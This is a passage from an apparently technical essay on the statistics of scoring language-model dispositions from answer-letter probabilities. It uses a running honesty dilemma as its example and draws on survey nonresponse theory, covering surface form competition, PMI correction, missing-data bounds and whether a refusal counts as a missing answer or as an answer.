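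These correlations show that a high option mass is no evidence that the answers are good, because much of that mass comes from the format. On MMLU without worked examples, showing models the options but no question raised the average option mass from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points but option mass by only about 3. The correlations do not show that competition is harmless, because listing the options changes the task as well as the option mass. If a base model has not learned to work with lettered lists, the format can hurt it more than reduced competition helps.

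Surface form competition could change the top answer even when the options have a high average share of the probability. With lettered options and no worked examples, OPT 30B put an average of 81% of its probability on the MMLU options, but the remaining probability was smaller than the gap between the top two options on fewer than 4% of the questions. The letters had similar probabilities, so even a small remainder exceeded that gap.

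The PMI correction improved accuracy in nearly every test where the prompt did not list the answer options, except for two small losses for OPT 30B on CommonsenseQA. When the prompt did list them, the correction usually lowered the accuracy of the strongest models. On MMLU with lettered options and no worked examples, it lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy from 64% to 54% and FLAN-T5's from 54% to 37%. Wiegreffe and colleagues predicted that the correction would become less useful as instruction-tuned models became common.

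### Tests on newer models

Later work mostly supports this prediction. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models, compared four scoring rules on 15 base models without showing the models the answer options. The PMI correction was best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, for ten on ARC-Challenge (a harder set of school science questions), and for none on ARC-Easy or HellaSwag. They recommend it for OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, and *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) still uses it for those three tests.

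In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared how well different scoring rules separate a model from random guessing. They tested 26 base models with 2 billion parameters and three with 7 to 9 billion. In pairs of evaluations that differed only in the scoring rule, the PMI correction did better in 66% of comparisons for the small models and 17% for the larger ones. Because they tested only three larger models, they call the differences suggestive.

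*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of wording. The researchers had another language model write up to five paraphrases of each option, then scored each option by its most probable version. In one example, a question about how to identify a mineral, a small model gave the correct answer, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", a log probability of -28.9, while "Weigh the mineral" got -11.6. The paraphrase "Streak test" got -10.6, nearly 90 million times as likely as the original wording, which made the correct option the highest-scoring one.

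Janeiro and colleagues also tested four open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. The English accuracies on ARC-Challenge for three of them show the pattern:

| Model | Original wording | Correct answer paraphrased | All options paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 57.4% | 66.4% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.8% | 71.8% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.2% | 72.4% | 66.5% |

The middle column overstates the effect, because taking the best of several versions can only help the option that has them. When every option had several versions, accuracy hardly changed. Their original wording had also lowered the wrong answers' scores, so the gains roughly cancelled. On HellaSwag, using several versions of every option lowered the larger models' English accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

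Comparisons between models were more sensitive to the measurement method than the accuracies themselves. Janeiro and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same documents, one on the English text and the other on a Spanish translation. On ARC-Easy, the English model with 1 billion parameters led its Spanish counterpart by 5.3 points under uncorrected scoring and by 4.4 points with the PMI correction. When both wrote their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. In a separate run with better prompts, paraphrasing all the options reduced the lead from 2.3 points to 0.3.

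Their method tests for sensitivity to wording in general, which is broader than surface form competition. It takes the maximum over paraphrases, whereas Wiegreffe and colleagues' definition uses the sum. The evidence also does not include the strongest current models.

### What carries over to dispositions

Accuracy depends only on which option has the highest probability. A disposition score uses an option's share of the probability, which competition can shift without changing the top answer. In the bath example, "whirlpool bath" has a renormalised share of 0.55 / 0.90, or 0.61. The remaining 0.10 is too small to change the top answer, but the share could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65, depending on which option's synonyms account for that 0.10.

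The shift depends on how unequally the options suffer. Let $f_A$ be the fraction of option A's probability that the scored token captures, and $f_B$ the same for B. The measured log-odds are then

$$\ln \frac{f_A \, P(Y_A)}{f_B \, P(Y_B)} = \ln \frac{P(Y_A)}{P(Y_B)} + \ln \frac{f_A}{f_B}$$

where $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ stand for all the wordings of each option. If both options lose half their probability to other wordings, the last term is zero and the score is correct even at a low option mass. In the shopkeeper item, "Point" has 0.06 and "Keep" has 0.04. Adding them to the letters gives 0.18 for A and 0.07 for B, and A's share falls from 0.80 to 0.72. The letter captured two thirds of A's probability but only 43% of B's, so competition made the model look more honest than it was. The rest of the fall to 0.57 in the full audit came from replies that opened with "I", "It" or "My".

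Swapping the order of the options does not remove this error, because the error comes from the option's text and moves with it to the other letter. Averaging over many items removes it only if the honest and deceptive options lose the same amount of probability on average. They may lose different amounts if the evaluator always writes the honest option as a specific action and the deceptive one as "keep quiet" or "do nothing", because the two kinds of option then have different numbers of natural wordings.

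Some disposition studies define their target so that surface form competition should not arise. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) defines a model's preference for an action as the total probability of all the token sequences that express it, averaged over several ways of asking. This is the right quantity, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how many of those sequences the evaluator can find. Other studies limit competition through their answer format. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), the options are labelled "1" and "2", and these two tokens held nearly all of the probability that the models' interfaces returned. In such cases, correcting for competition cannot change the top answer or the probability shares much.

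When the option mass is low, an evaluator of values has to choose among corrections without an answer key. Holtzman and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could see that dividing by the prior helped on OpenBookQA and hurt on HellaSwag. The choice of score can change the result considerably. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares, for eight models, the ranking of values implied by the probabilities of candidate responses with the ranking from PVQ-40, a questionnaire about personal values. The average rank correlation was 0.31 when the score was a response's total log probability and -0.04 when it was the average per token, and the data don't show which figure is correct.

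A further problem is that dividing by a prior changes what the score measures. An uncorrected probability estimates how often a model would give an answer, whereas the PMI ratio measures how much the item raises that answer's probability relative to the prior. Suppose the shopkeeper item has no letters, and after reading it a model gives "tell her" a probability of 0.12 and "keep quiet" 0.03. After the task prompt alone, the probabilities are 0.0006 and 0.0001. The item has made "tell her" 200 times as likely and "keep quiet" 300 times as likely, so the corrected score is higher for "keep quiet", although the model would say "tell her" four times as often.

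Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the same effect in tests of knowledge. An option that answers many different questions has a high prior, which lowers its corrected score, so competition between wordings is replaced by competition between questions for the same answer. This is a serious problem when measuring a disposition. A model that recommends telling the truth in almost every situation may well give honest phrases a high probability before it has read any particular dilemma. Dividing by that probability removes the general tendency, which is part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

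The objection is weaker for lettered options, where the prior after a bare "Answer:" mostly reflects a bias toward one letter. Removing that bias is legitimate, but averaging over both orders of the options already reduces it. The average also still estimates how the model would answer.

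## When does discarding the other tokens bias the score?

On the shopkeeper item, the letter probabilities make the model 80% honest, while the audit of its full replies gives 57%. How wrong the 0.80 is depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. "How the model would answer" can mean at least three quantities:

| Target | What it measures | Shopkeeper item |
|---|---|---|
| Overall share | The fraction of all free responses that choose A | 0.375 |
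| Decided share | The fraction that choose A among the free responses that choose either option | 0.57 |
| Forced share | The fraction that would choose A if the model had to choose | Unknown |

Predicting what users will read requires the overall share, which counts a refusal as a reply that did not recommend honesty. The decided share suits a comparison with an opinion poll that leaves out people who gave no opinion. The forced share matters if the model will be used where it cannot decline, for instance as a component that must return one of two labels.

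The audit cannot determine the forced share, because replies that declined to choose have a total probability of 0.34, and how they would split between A and B is unknown. If requiring a choice changed only these replies, the forced share would lie between 0.375, if they all became B, and 0.715, if they all became A. The renormalised share of 0.80 is therefore too high for all three targets.

### Three kinds of missing answers

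Survey statisticians distinguish unit nonresponse, where a person in the sample never takes part, from item nonresponse, where a person takes part but skips a question or gives an unusable answer. A free response such as "Point out the mistake" resembles item nonresponse, because the model chose an option but the evaluator's method failed to record it.

Rubin, in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), worked out when a researcher may ignore the process that makes data go missing. Statisticians now divide such processes into three kinds, which Stef van Buuren illustrates with a weighing scale in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*:

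- *Missing completely at random:* every case has the same chance of being missing. The scale's batteries run out, whatever is on it.
- *Missing at random:* the chance is the same within groups that the observed data define. The scale fails more often on a soft surface, and somebody wrote down the surface for each weighing.
- *Missing not at random:* the chance varies in a way that the observed data do not account for. The scale fails more often under heavy objects, or people with weak opinions answer a poll less often.

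The middle name is misleading, because data that are "missing at random" can follow a strong pattern as long as the researcher has recorded what drives it. Statisticians have also used the term inconsistently, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) show in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*. They write *Y* for the complete list of values and *M* for the pattern of which values are present. The data are missing at random if

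$$P(M = m \mid Y = y) = P(M = m \mid Y = y^*)$$

for any two lists $y$ and $y^*$ that agree on every value the pattern $m$ leaves visible. In their example the complete values are 10, 3, 4 and 2, and the 3 is missing. The condition requires a gap in second place to be equally likely whatever number belongs there. Rubin's original version covers only the pattern that actually occurred, while most later authors require the equation to hold for every pattern that could have occurred.

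To apply this to answer letters, we can treat each free response that chooses an option as one case, and its answer as missing if the response does not begin with the scored letter. An item with one wording and one option order has no recorded information for forming groups, so "missing at random" and "missing completely at random" both require that the same proportion of replies begin with the scored letter whether they choose A or B. The shopkeeper item fails this requirement. Replies that choose A have a total probability of 0.375, of which replies beginning with the letter make up 0.12, or 32%. For B, they make up 0.03 of 0.285, or 11%. These proportions are the captured fractions $f_A$ and $f_B$ from the log-odds formula for surface form competition, extended to replies with a preamble.

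The intermediate case can arise when the options are shown in two orders. A model might begin 90% of its replies with a bare letter in one order and 30% in the other, whichever option it chooses. The answers are then missing at random given the order, so the renormalised share is correct within each order, and so is the average of the two shares. But adding the letter probabilities from both orders before dividing would give the first order three times the weight of the second.

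### The covariance formula

For a survey mean, the size of the error has a simple expression. Suppose that each person *k* in the population has a probability $\phi_k$ of responding if asked, called the response propensity, and would give the answer $Y_k$. The mean among respondents then differs from the population mean by approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, Y)}{\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average propensity. The covariance is the average product of the two quantities minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when people with high values of *Y* are also likelier to respond. The statistician Jelke Bethlehem published the formula in 1988, and Robert Groves brought a simplified version to a wider audience of survey researchers in 2006.

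In an invented example, half of a population would say yes to a question and half would say no. Those who would say yes respond with probability 0.8, and the others respond with probability 0.4. The average propensity to respond is 0.6, and its covariance with a yes answer is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the bias is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. Two thirds of the respondents say yes, compared with half of the population.

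Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, draws out when the bias vanishes. It does so if everyone has the same propensity, or if propensity is unrelated to the answer. In both cases a low response rate costs only precision. When neither holds, a low response rate magnifies the bias, because the average propensity is in the denominator. The largest possible bias is

$$S_Y \sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar{\phi}} - 1}$$

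where $S_Y$ is the standard deviation of the answers. With the 60% response rate typical of Statistics Netherlands, this is 0.82 standard deviations. For a Dutch web survey that some 170,000 people chose to fill in, out of 12.8 million adults, it is 8.6, which shows that a very large sample can still carry a very large risk of bias.

*Nonresponse Bias* (Koch and Blohm, 2016) describes two ways the covariance arises. The answer can affect whether people respond, as when people who read poorly fail to complete a written questionnaire about literacy. A common cause can also affect both, as when interest in politics makes people more likely to vote and to take part in an election survey.

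Flores Cervantes (2016) notes in *A More Unified Statistical Approach to Nonresponse and Weighting Adjustments* that the formula assumes everyone has a positive propensity to respond, although some people never answer surveys. The formula describes unadjusted means, so it does not cover estimates that a researcher has already weighted. It also treats propensities as fixed, but the same person may be more likely to answer by telephone than by post, and more likely to refuse on a third call than on the first. Applying the formula requires the covariance, which Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, call hard to estimate because it depends on the answers of people who did not respond.

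### Response rates predict bias poorly

Since the covariance is hard to obtain, researchers have often judged surveys by their response rate alone. Groves and Emilia Peytcheva tested this practice in 2008 using 59 studies that had figures for both the respondents and the full sample, including nonrespondents. This gave them 959 comparisons. For each one, they divided the absolute difference between the two figures by the full-sample figure. A survey that reported 44% when the full-sample figure was 40% would be off by 10%.

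The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) summarises the result as very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias. Tourangeau's *Science and survey management* (2021) reports a reanalysis with Michael Brick that kept 955 of the comparisons. The correlation between a survey's response rate and the size of the bias was −0.19, so the response rate accounted for about 4% of the variation in bias (the square of the correlation). For proportions, when bias was measured in percentage points, the correlation was −0.32, and the response rate accounted for about 10% of the variation.

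Response rate predicts a study's average bias better than it predicts the bias in a single estimate. When Brick and Tourangeau averaged the bias within each study and gave more weight to studies with more estimates, the correlations strengthened to between −0.40 and −0.55. Differences between studies accounted for 21% to 40% of the variation in bias, and differences between questions in the same survey accounted for the rest. A low response rate is therefore a reasonable sign of bias in a survey as a whole, but it doesn't reliably show which results are wrong.

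A survey's response rate can be a poor guide to its nonresponse bias. The National Research Council describes a Pew Research Center experiment that compared a five-day survey with a 25% response rate to a longer, more rigorous one with a 50% rate. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 questions. But estimates of volunteering varied greatly from survey to survey, because volunteers are also more likely to answer surveys. This pattern held within demographic groups, so weighting by age or sex could not remove the resulting bias.

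### The bias of a renormalised share

Option mass plays the part of the response rate in an answer-token evaluation, and the same reasoning gives an exact formula for the bias. Let *m* be the option mass and *s* the renormalised share of A. Let *r* be the probability of replies that choose an option without beginning with its letter, and *q* the fraction of those replies that choose A. The decided share is then

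$$\frac{ms + rq}{m + r}$$

Now write *w* for $r/(m+r)$, the fraction of all answering probability that lies outside the option tokens. The decided share becomes $(1-w)s + wq$, and subtracting it from the score leaves

$$\text{bias} = s - \big[(1-w)s + wq\big] = w(s - q)$$

In the shopkeeper item, *r* is 0.51, so *w* is 0.51 / 0.66, or 0.77. Those replies divide evenly between the options, so *q* is 0.50. The bias is 0.77 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.23, and correcting for it lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.57.

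Koch and Blohm give the same expression for surveys, as the nonresponse rate multiplied by the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. The covariance formula gives the same result. Among replies that choose an option, 32% of those choosing A and 11% of those choosing B begin with the letter, for an average of 0.227. The covariance between beginning with the letter and choosing A is 0.053, and 0.053 / 0.227 is 0.23.

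Option mass does not appear in the formula except through *w*. These four invented items all have a renormalised share of 0.80:

| Option mass | Contents of the residual mass | *w* | *q* | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Refusals only | 0 | – | 0 |
| 0.15 | Answers in words, 80% choosing A | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.15 | The shopkeeper item's mixture | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | Answers in words, all choosing B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 |

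The last item has six times the option mass of the first two and a larger bias. Still, a high option mass limits how large the bias can be. Because *w* is at most the residual mass and the difference between *s* and *q* is at most 1, the score can differ from the decided share by at most the residual mass. At an option mass of 0.99, the error is at most 0.01, provided that the letters really mean the options.

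The calculation for the overall share is the same, except that the whole residual mass replaces *w*. In the shopkeeper item, replies that choose A account for 0.255 of the 0.85 residual mass, or 30%. The score therefore exceeds the overall share by 0.85 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.425. Refusals don't affect the decided share, but they always lower the overall share because they never choose A.

### What if the model had to choose?

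Dividing by the option mass is sometimes defended as an estimate of the forced share. The defence needs an assumption about what happens when an alternative disappears, and the standard one is the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce formulated in 1959. It holds that the ratio between the chances of choosing two items stays the same whatever other items are available. Let *D* stand for declining. Then

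$$\frac{P(A \mid \{A, B\})}{P(B \mid \{A, B\})} = \frac{P(A \mid \{A, B, D\})}{P(B \mid \{A, B, D\})}$$

where the braces show the available alternatives. In the shopkeeper item, the right-hand side is 0.375 / 0.285, or 1.32. If the axiom held, taking away the possibility of declining would divide the 0.34 between A and B in that ratio, and the forced share would equal the decided share of 0.57.

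The best-known objection to Luce's axiom comes from the economist Gerard Debreu in 1960. In Blavatskyy's (2023) version, a traveller chooses between a car and a blue bus, each with probability one half. A red bus, identical except for its colour, is then added. The traveller still takes the car half of the time, and now takes each bus a quarter of the time. The ratio of car to blue bus has gone from 1 to 2, although under the axiom it cannot change. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) write that experiments on human choice have documented systematic violations of Luce's model, and that this is the most famous type.

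Forcing a choice removes the option to decline, much like cancelling the red bus, whose passengers would move to the blue bus rather than the car. Declining may likewise be a close substitute for one of the remaining options. A reply that avoids giving advice about the customer's money partly resembles "keep quiet", so a model that declines might mostly choose B if it had to choose. If 0.30 of the declining probability went to B and 0.04 to A, A's forced share would be 0.415. The model would then favour deception, whereas the axiom implies a modest preference for honesty and the letter score indicates a strong one.

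The axiom holds exactly for tokens, as opposed to answers. The ratio of A's probability to B's depends only on their two logits, so deleting other tokens from the vocabulary leaves it unchanged. If the evaluator's software blocks every token except the two letters, the model will produce A with probability 0.80. The renormalised share is therefore a correct prediction for a system that forces answers in this way. It may not be correct for a prompt that tells the model it must choose, because the added instruction changes the text and the model computes new logits for every token, including A and B.

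### Bounds that assume nothing about the missing answers

An evaluator who has only the letter probabilities can still say what they rule out. Every reply in the residual mass might choose B, or every one might choose A. The overall share therefore lies between

$$P(A) \quad \text{and} \quad P(A) + R = 1 - P(B)$$

where *R* is the residual mass. For the shopkeeper item this runs from 0.12 to 0.97. These are worst-case bounds, and their width is always the residual mass, here 0.85.

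Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, developed such bounds for surveys. Their main example is a study of young Americans with a target sample of 6,812. In 1991, 4,332 reported having a job, 1,224 reported having none, and employment status was unknown for the other 1,256. Among those who answered, 78% had a job. The rate for the whole sample would be 64% if none of the missing people worked and 82% if all of them did. Sampling error added only about one percentage point at either end, so the missing answers were by far the larger source of uncertainty. A language model's forward pass has no sampling error, so the entire 0.12-to-0.97 range comes from not knowing the answers in the other replies.

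For the decided share, the evaluator also does not know which of the unseen replies choose an option at all. Horowitz and Manski treat the same problem with the unemployment rate, which counts only people in the labour force. Someone who did not answer might have been unemployed, employed or outside the labour force. The rate among those who answered was 6.4%, and the bounds were 5.0% and 26.3%. The letters are a simpler case. The decided share excludes replies that decline, so its extreme values occur when every unseen reply chooses an option, and the bounds are again 0.12 and 0.97. The same bounds hold for the forced share if requiring a choice does not change any reply that already chose an option.

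An estimate inside the bounds can still depend on an implausible assumption. The survey's official weights raised the estimated employment rate to 79.6%, and Horowitz and Manski calculated that this implied a rate of 86.7% among the missing people. In other research, people who dropped out of the study were less likely to work than those who stayed. Similarly, reporting the renormalised score of 0.80 as the overall share assumes that 80% of the unseen replies choose A, whereas 30% did in the audit.

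*Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (Jiang and Ding, 2018) reports that William Cochran discussed such bounds for surveys in 1953 and abandoned them as too wide to be useful. On rating scales, the bounds widen with the length of the scale. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) shows that for ratings from 1 to *M*, the bounds on the mean are (*M* − 1) times the missing fraction apart. With a residual mass of 0.85 on a five-point scale, they are 3.4 points apart out of a possible 4.

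Jiang and Ding narrow the bounds by sorting missing cases according to why they are missing. In a survey of HIV in rural Malawi, some people's results were missing because they had refused the test or were in hospital, reasons that may well be related to infection. Others had moved away, and Jiang and Ding assumed that infection was as common among them as in the population. Sorting the cases this way cut the width of the bounds by more than half.

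An evaluator might treat template whitespace in the same way. Suppose A has a probability of 0.30, B has 0.10, a line break has 0.50 and other tokens have 0.10. Without any assumption, the overall share of replies that choose A lies between 0.30 and 0.90. If replies after a line break choose A as often as the model's replies do in general, the evaluator can leave them out and divide by the remaining 0.50. The share then lies between 0.30 / 0.50 and 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.60 and 0.80.

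Chen and colleagues use another kind of extra information, a language model's estimate of how satisfied each customer was. Customers often leave no rating, but the company keeps the conversation, and the model bases its estimate on that. The estimate can be inaccurate, as long as it is unrelated to whether the rating is missing once the true rating and the other recorded facts are taken into account. In experiments with customer-service dialogues, the intervals became about 89% narrower.

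### When can two models be ranked?

The bounds also show which comparisons can be made from the letter probabilities alone. Within one item with two options, A is certain to be the more common choice exactly when P(A) exceeds one half, which is the condition of Wiegreffe and colleagues.

For two models, the question is whether their ranges overlap. Model X is certainly more honest than model Y if X's lowest possible value is above Y's highest:

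$$P_X(A) > 1 - P_Y(B)$$

Over a whole set of items, the same test applies to the average probabilities. The following three invented models show how little the scores reveal about it:

| Model | P(A) | P(B) | Renormalised share | Possible overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.81 |
| Y | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Z | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.12 to 0.97 |

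X ranks above Y whatever the unseen replies contain. Z has the same score as X, but its range contains both of theirs, so it might be the most honest of the three or the least.

If both models have the same option mass *m* on an item, a little algebra turns the test into a condition on their scores:

$$s_X - s_Y > \frac{1 - m}{m}$$

At an option mass of 0.95, a gap of more than 0.053 between scores is enough. The gap must exceed 0.11 at an option mass of 0.90 and 0.25 at 0.80. At 0.50 or below, no gap is large enough, because scores cannot differ by more than 1.

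A ranking that fails this demanding standard may still be right, because if discarding the other tokens shifted both models' scores by the same amount, the comparison wouldn't change. Cappelletti and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how often they begin a reply with an option letter, so equal shifts would be a coincidence. The evaluator would have to audit both models to confirm that the shifts were equal.

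### Averages over many items

So far the bias has come from within a single item. A further one can arise when an evaluator combines items. The usual score is the plain mean of the renormalised shares, in which every item counts equally. Some procedures produce a different average without the evaluator intending it. If somebody samples 100 replies to each item, throws away those that do not begin with a letter, and pools the remaining letters, then an item that yields 90 letters counts nine times as much as one that yields 10. The result approaches a mean weighted by option mass:

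$$\frac{\sum_i m_i s_i}{\sum_i m_i} = \bar{s} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m, s)}{\bar{m}}$$

The equality follows from dividing the numerator and denominator by the number of items. The numerator becomes the average of $m_i s_i$, which equals $\mathrm{Cov}(m,s) + \bar{m}\bar{s}$ by the definition of covariance. The result is Bethlehem's formula again, with items in place of people and option mass in place of the propensity to respond.

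For example, four items might have option masses of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 and honest shares of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The plain mean of the honest shares is 0.60. Their covariance with option mass is 0.42 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.12, and dividing it by the mean option mass of 0.50 gives 0.24. The weighted mean is therefore 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84. Dropping the two items with little option mass would raise the mean further, to 0.90.

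Such a correlation could arise if a model answers with a bare letter when a dilemma has an obvious honest solution, but starts to discuss or decline when honesty has drawbacks. Weighting by option mass would then give more weight to the items on which the model is most honest, much as a poll overrepresents people with strong opinions if others tend not to answer.

The plain mean avoids this weighting, but it isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Each of the two items with little option mass has probabilities of 0.03 on A and 0.07 on B, so its overall share could be anything from 0.03 to 0.93. For the other two items the range is 0.81 to 0.91. The average over all four items could therefore be anything from 0.42 to 0.92, a range that includes both 0.60 and 0.84.

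### Where the analogy with surveys breaks

A person who skips a survey question usually has an answer that the researcher did not see. For example, an employed person who refuses an interview is still employed. The residual mass, however, belongs to one model that can continue the same prompt in many ways, and a reply that declines may correspond to no choice between A and B at all. The forced share is therefore a prediction about a different prompt or decoding rule, rather than a fact about the original replies that better measurement would uncover.

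Bethlehem calls response propensities a theoretical concept. Survey researchers introduce them to describe decisions they cannot observe, and then have to estimate them from a statistical model. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can read the option mass directly. The survey formula is also approximate, because the number of respondents varies from one sample to the next, whereas the version for renormalised shares is exact.

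The most useful difference from a survey is that the evaluator can sample the responses that begin with the discarded tokens. Survey organisations can follow up with nonrespondents, but the National Research Council notes that follow-ups are expensive and need a high response rate themselves. Koch and Blohm add that follow-ups sometimes use a shorter questionnaire or a different survey method, which makes the new answers harder to compare with the old. With a language model, the evaluator can sample continuations from any first token as many times as they like without changing the original prompt.

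Each token that the evaluator audits narrows the bounds. In the shopkeeper item, treating the sampled fractions as exact, the possible values of the decided share shrink as follows:

| First tokens audited | Probability still unseen | Lowest decided share | Highest decided share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| "I" | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| "I" and "It" | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| All five | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

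Auditing two tokens is enough to rule out the original score of 0.80, but even a complete audit leaves the forced share anywhere between 0.375 and 0.715. More samples from the same prompt will not narrow that range, because they only produce more replies that decline to answer.

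## Is a refusal a missing answer or an answer?

In the shopkeeper item, replies that decline to choose have a probability of 0.34, which is higher than that of replies that recommend keeping quiet. An evaluator can treat these refusals as missing data, assuming that the model leans toward A or B and the refusal hides which. The evaluator should then leave them out or estimate which option the model leans toward. The evaluator can instead treat declining as part of the behaviour under study. A shopkeeper who asks for advice and reads "I can't advise on this" has received the model's answer, so an evaluator who deletes that reply misreports what the model does.

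Survey researchers have also long disagreed about whether "don't know" is a missing answer or an answer. But they have the advantage that other evidence, such as an election result, sometimes shows what those respondents thought.

### Why people decline to answer

In 2002, Paul Beatty and Douglas Herrmann proposed a model of how respondents decide whether to answer a question. The decision depends first on what the respondent knows. They may recall the answer at once, recall it with some effort, be able only to estimate it, or be unable even to guess. The respondent also judges how exact an answer the interviewer wants. Somebody who saw a doctor five or six times last year might say "six" in one interview and "don't know" in another that seems to require a precise count. Finally, the respondent decides what to reveal, and may keep a known answer private.

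On this account, people say "don't know" when they can't answer and refuse when they don't want to. But people also say "don't know" to politely avoid stating an opinion, so the wording of a reply doesn't reliably show the reason for it.

Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, found evidence of such avoidance in a question about whether the US government should ensure that black and white children go to the same schools. In the 1992 National Election Study, 35.3% of respondents gave no opinion. Berinsky suspected that many of them opposed government involvement and feared that saying so would make them look racist. The test used two equations, estimated together:

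$$\text{answers if } a + u > 0, \qquad \text{supports integration if } b + v > 0$$

Here *a* is a person's willingness to answer, predicted from recorded facts such as their political knowledge and the number of calls the interviewer needed to reach them. Their predicted support for integration is *b*, and *u* and *v* stand for everything the recorded facts leave out. If *u* and *v* are uncorrelated, people who abstained hold the same views on average as people with the same recorded characteristics who answered. Berinsky's estimate of the correlation was positive and almost three times its standard error, so those who answered were more favourable to integration than similar people who abstained, and the poll overstated support.

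The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody recorded the missing opinions. To check the method, Berinsky applied it to polls before New York's racially charged 1989 mayoral election, and its estimates were closer to the result than the polls' own figures.

The case for treating a person's refusal as missing data applies where one of the answers carries a social penalty. Honesty tests of models are partly similar, because developers train models not to recommend deception.

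### Does a no-opinion option remove guesses?

Other people decline because they have no opinion. If that is the usual reason, offering a "don't know" option should remove guesses and improve the data. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick and colleagues (2002) compared this explanation with satisficing, which means giving a response that is just good enough to get by. A respondent who could form an opinion with a little thought may choose "don't know" to avoid the effort.

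Their evidence came from nine experiments in three household surveys. People with the least education chose the option most often, which fits both explanations. But offering it did not improve the quality of the remaining answers, as it would have if it were removing guesses. Many survey organisations now leave the option out.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, repeated the comparison online with 4,810 Americans and eight policy questions. A random half could answer "don't know", and everyone could skip questions. People without the "don't know" option skipped a question 10 times out of 19,240. Those with it gave no opinion 15% of the time, and 38.5% of them chose "don't know" on the estate tax.

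Average support for the policies fell from 67.3% of respondents to 58.8%. But among respondents who took a side, the share in support changed by only about one percentage point, which could be chance.

The average change was small, but it was larger among people who knew little about politics. Without a "don't know" option, they divided almost evenly over whether to keep the estate tax. With it, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. The gap between the least and the best informed changed by more than five points on four of the eight issues, and on two of them it changed direction. One respondent, who first answered "don't know" and was later asked the same question without that option, wrote to say that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

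So some people who say "don't know" have an opinion and others don't, and the proportion varies with the question. The response is informative either way. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (Graham, 2021) examined 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the percentage of people who said "don't know" explained about half the variation in how confident the others were in their answers. An evaluator could look for a similar pattern in a model by comparing how often it declines each item with how evenly its remaining answers are split.

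### Offering a model the option

People without a firm view tend to choose the middle of a scale, but some choose "don't know" instead when it is offered. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested nine models for this shift in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* They added "don't know" to 126 questions from Pew surveys and sampled 50 answers to each question with and without it. The middle option's share of answers fell, as it would with people, in the three Llama 2 base models, by between 2.4 and 4.3 percentage points. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose by 11.9 points.

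The base models may agree with people only because adding an option lowers the share left for the others. A model with no opinion that chose evenly among five letters would give the middle one 20%. Adding a sixth letter would lower that to 16.7%, a drop of 3.3 points.

Tjuatja and colleagues sampled single tokens until they had 50 valid letters and discarded everything else, including refusals that were not on the list of options. Llama 2 7B needed about 70 batches of 100 tokens on average to produce 50 valid letters. They also tried GPT-4, but it gave no valid letter in 50 attempts on nearly a quarter of the questions, and its replies tended to open with phrases like "As a language model" or "This is subjective". They left it out of the study. In survey terms, this turned item nonresponse (unanswered questions) into unit nonresponse (a missing respondent), so the published comparison does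 not reflect how often GPT-4 declined to give opinions.

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) did the opposite in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* and removed the "don't know" option. They asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, each in 12 versions and 25 times per version, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. Removing "don't know" hardly affected the answers of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Phi-3.5. The answers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B moved slightly toward the middle of the scale. Reversing the order of the options generally changed a model's answers more than removing "don't know" did.

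Rupprecht and colleagues also measured how often each model gave no usable opinion, either by choosing "don't know" or by failing to return a valid label. The rate was typically below 10% for Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-3.5 and Mistral 7B, but often above 30% for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It also varied by topic. Qwen2.5-7B gave no usable opinion 91.3% of the time on questions about elections, which they suspect reflects restrictions on sensitive subjects. An opinion distribution built from the other 8.7% would be weak evidence of how the model responds to those questions. The combined rate also does not distinguish deliberately declining to answer from failing to follow the format.

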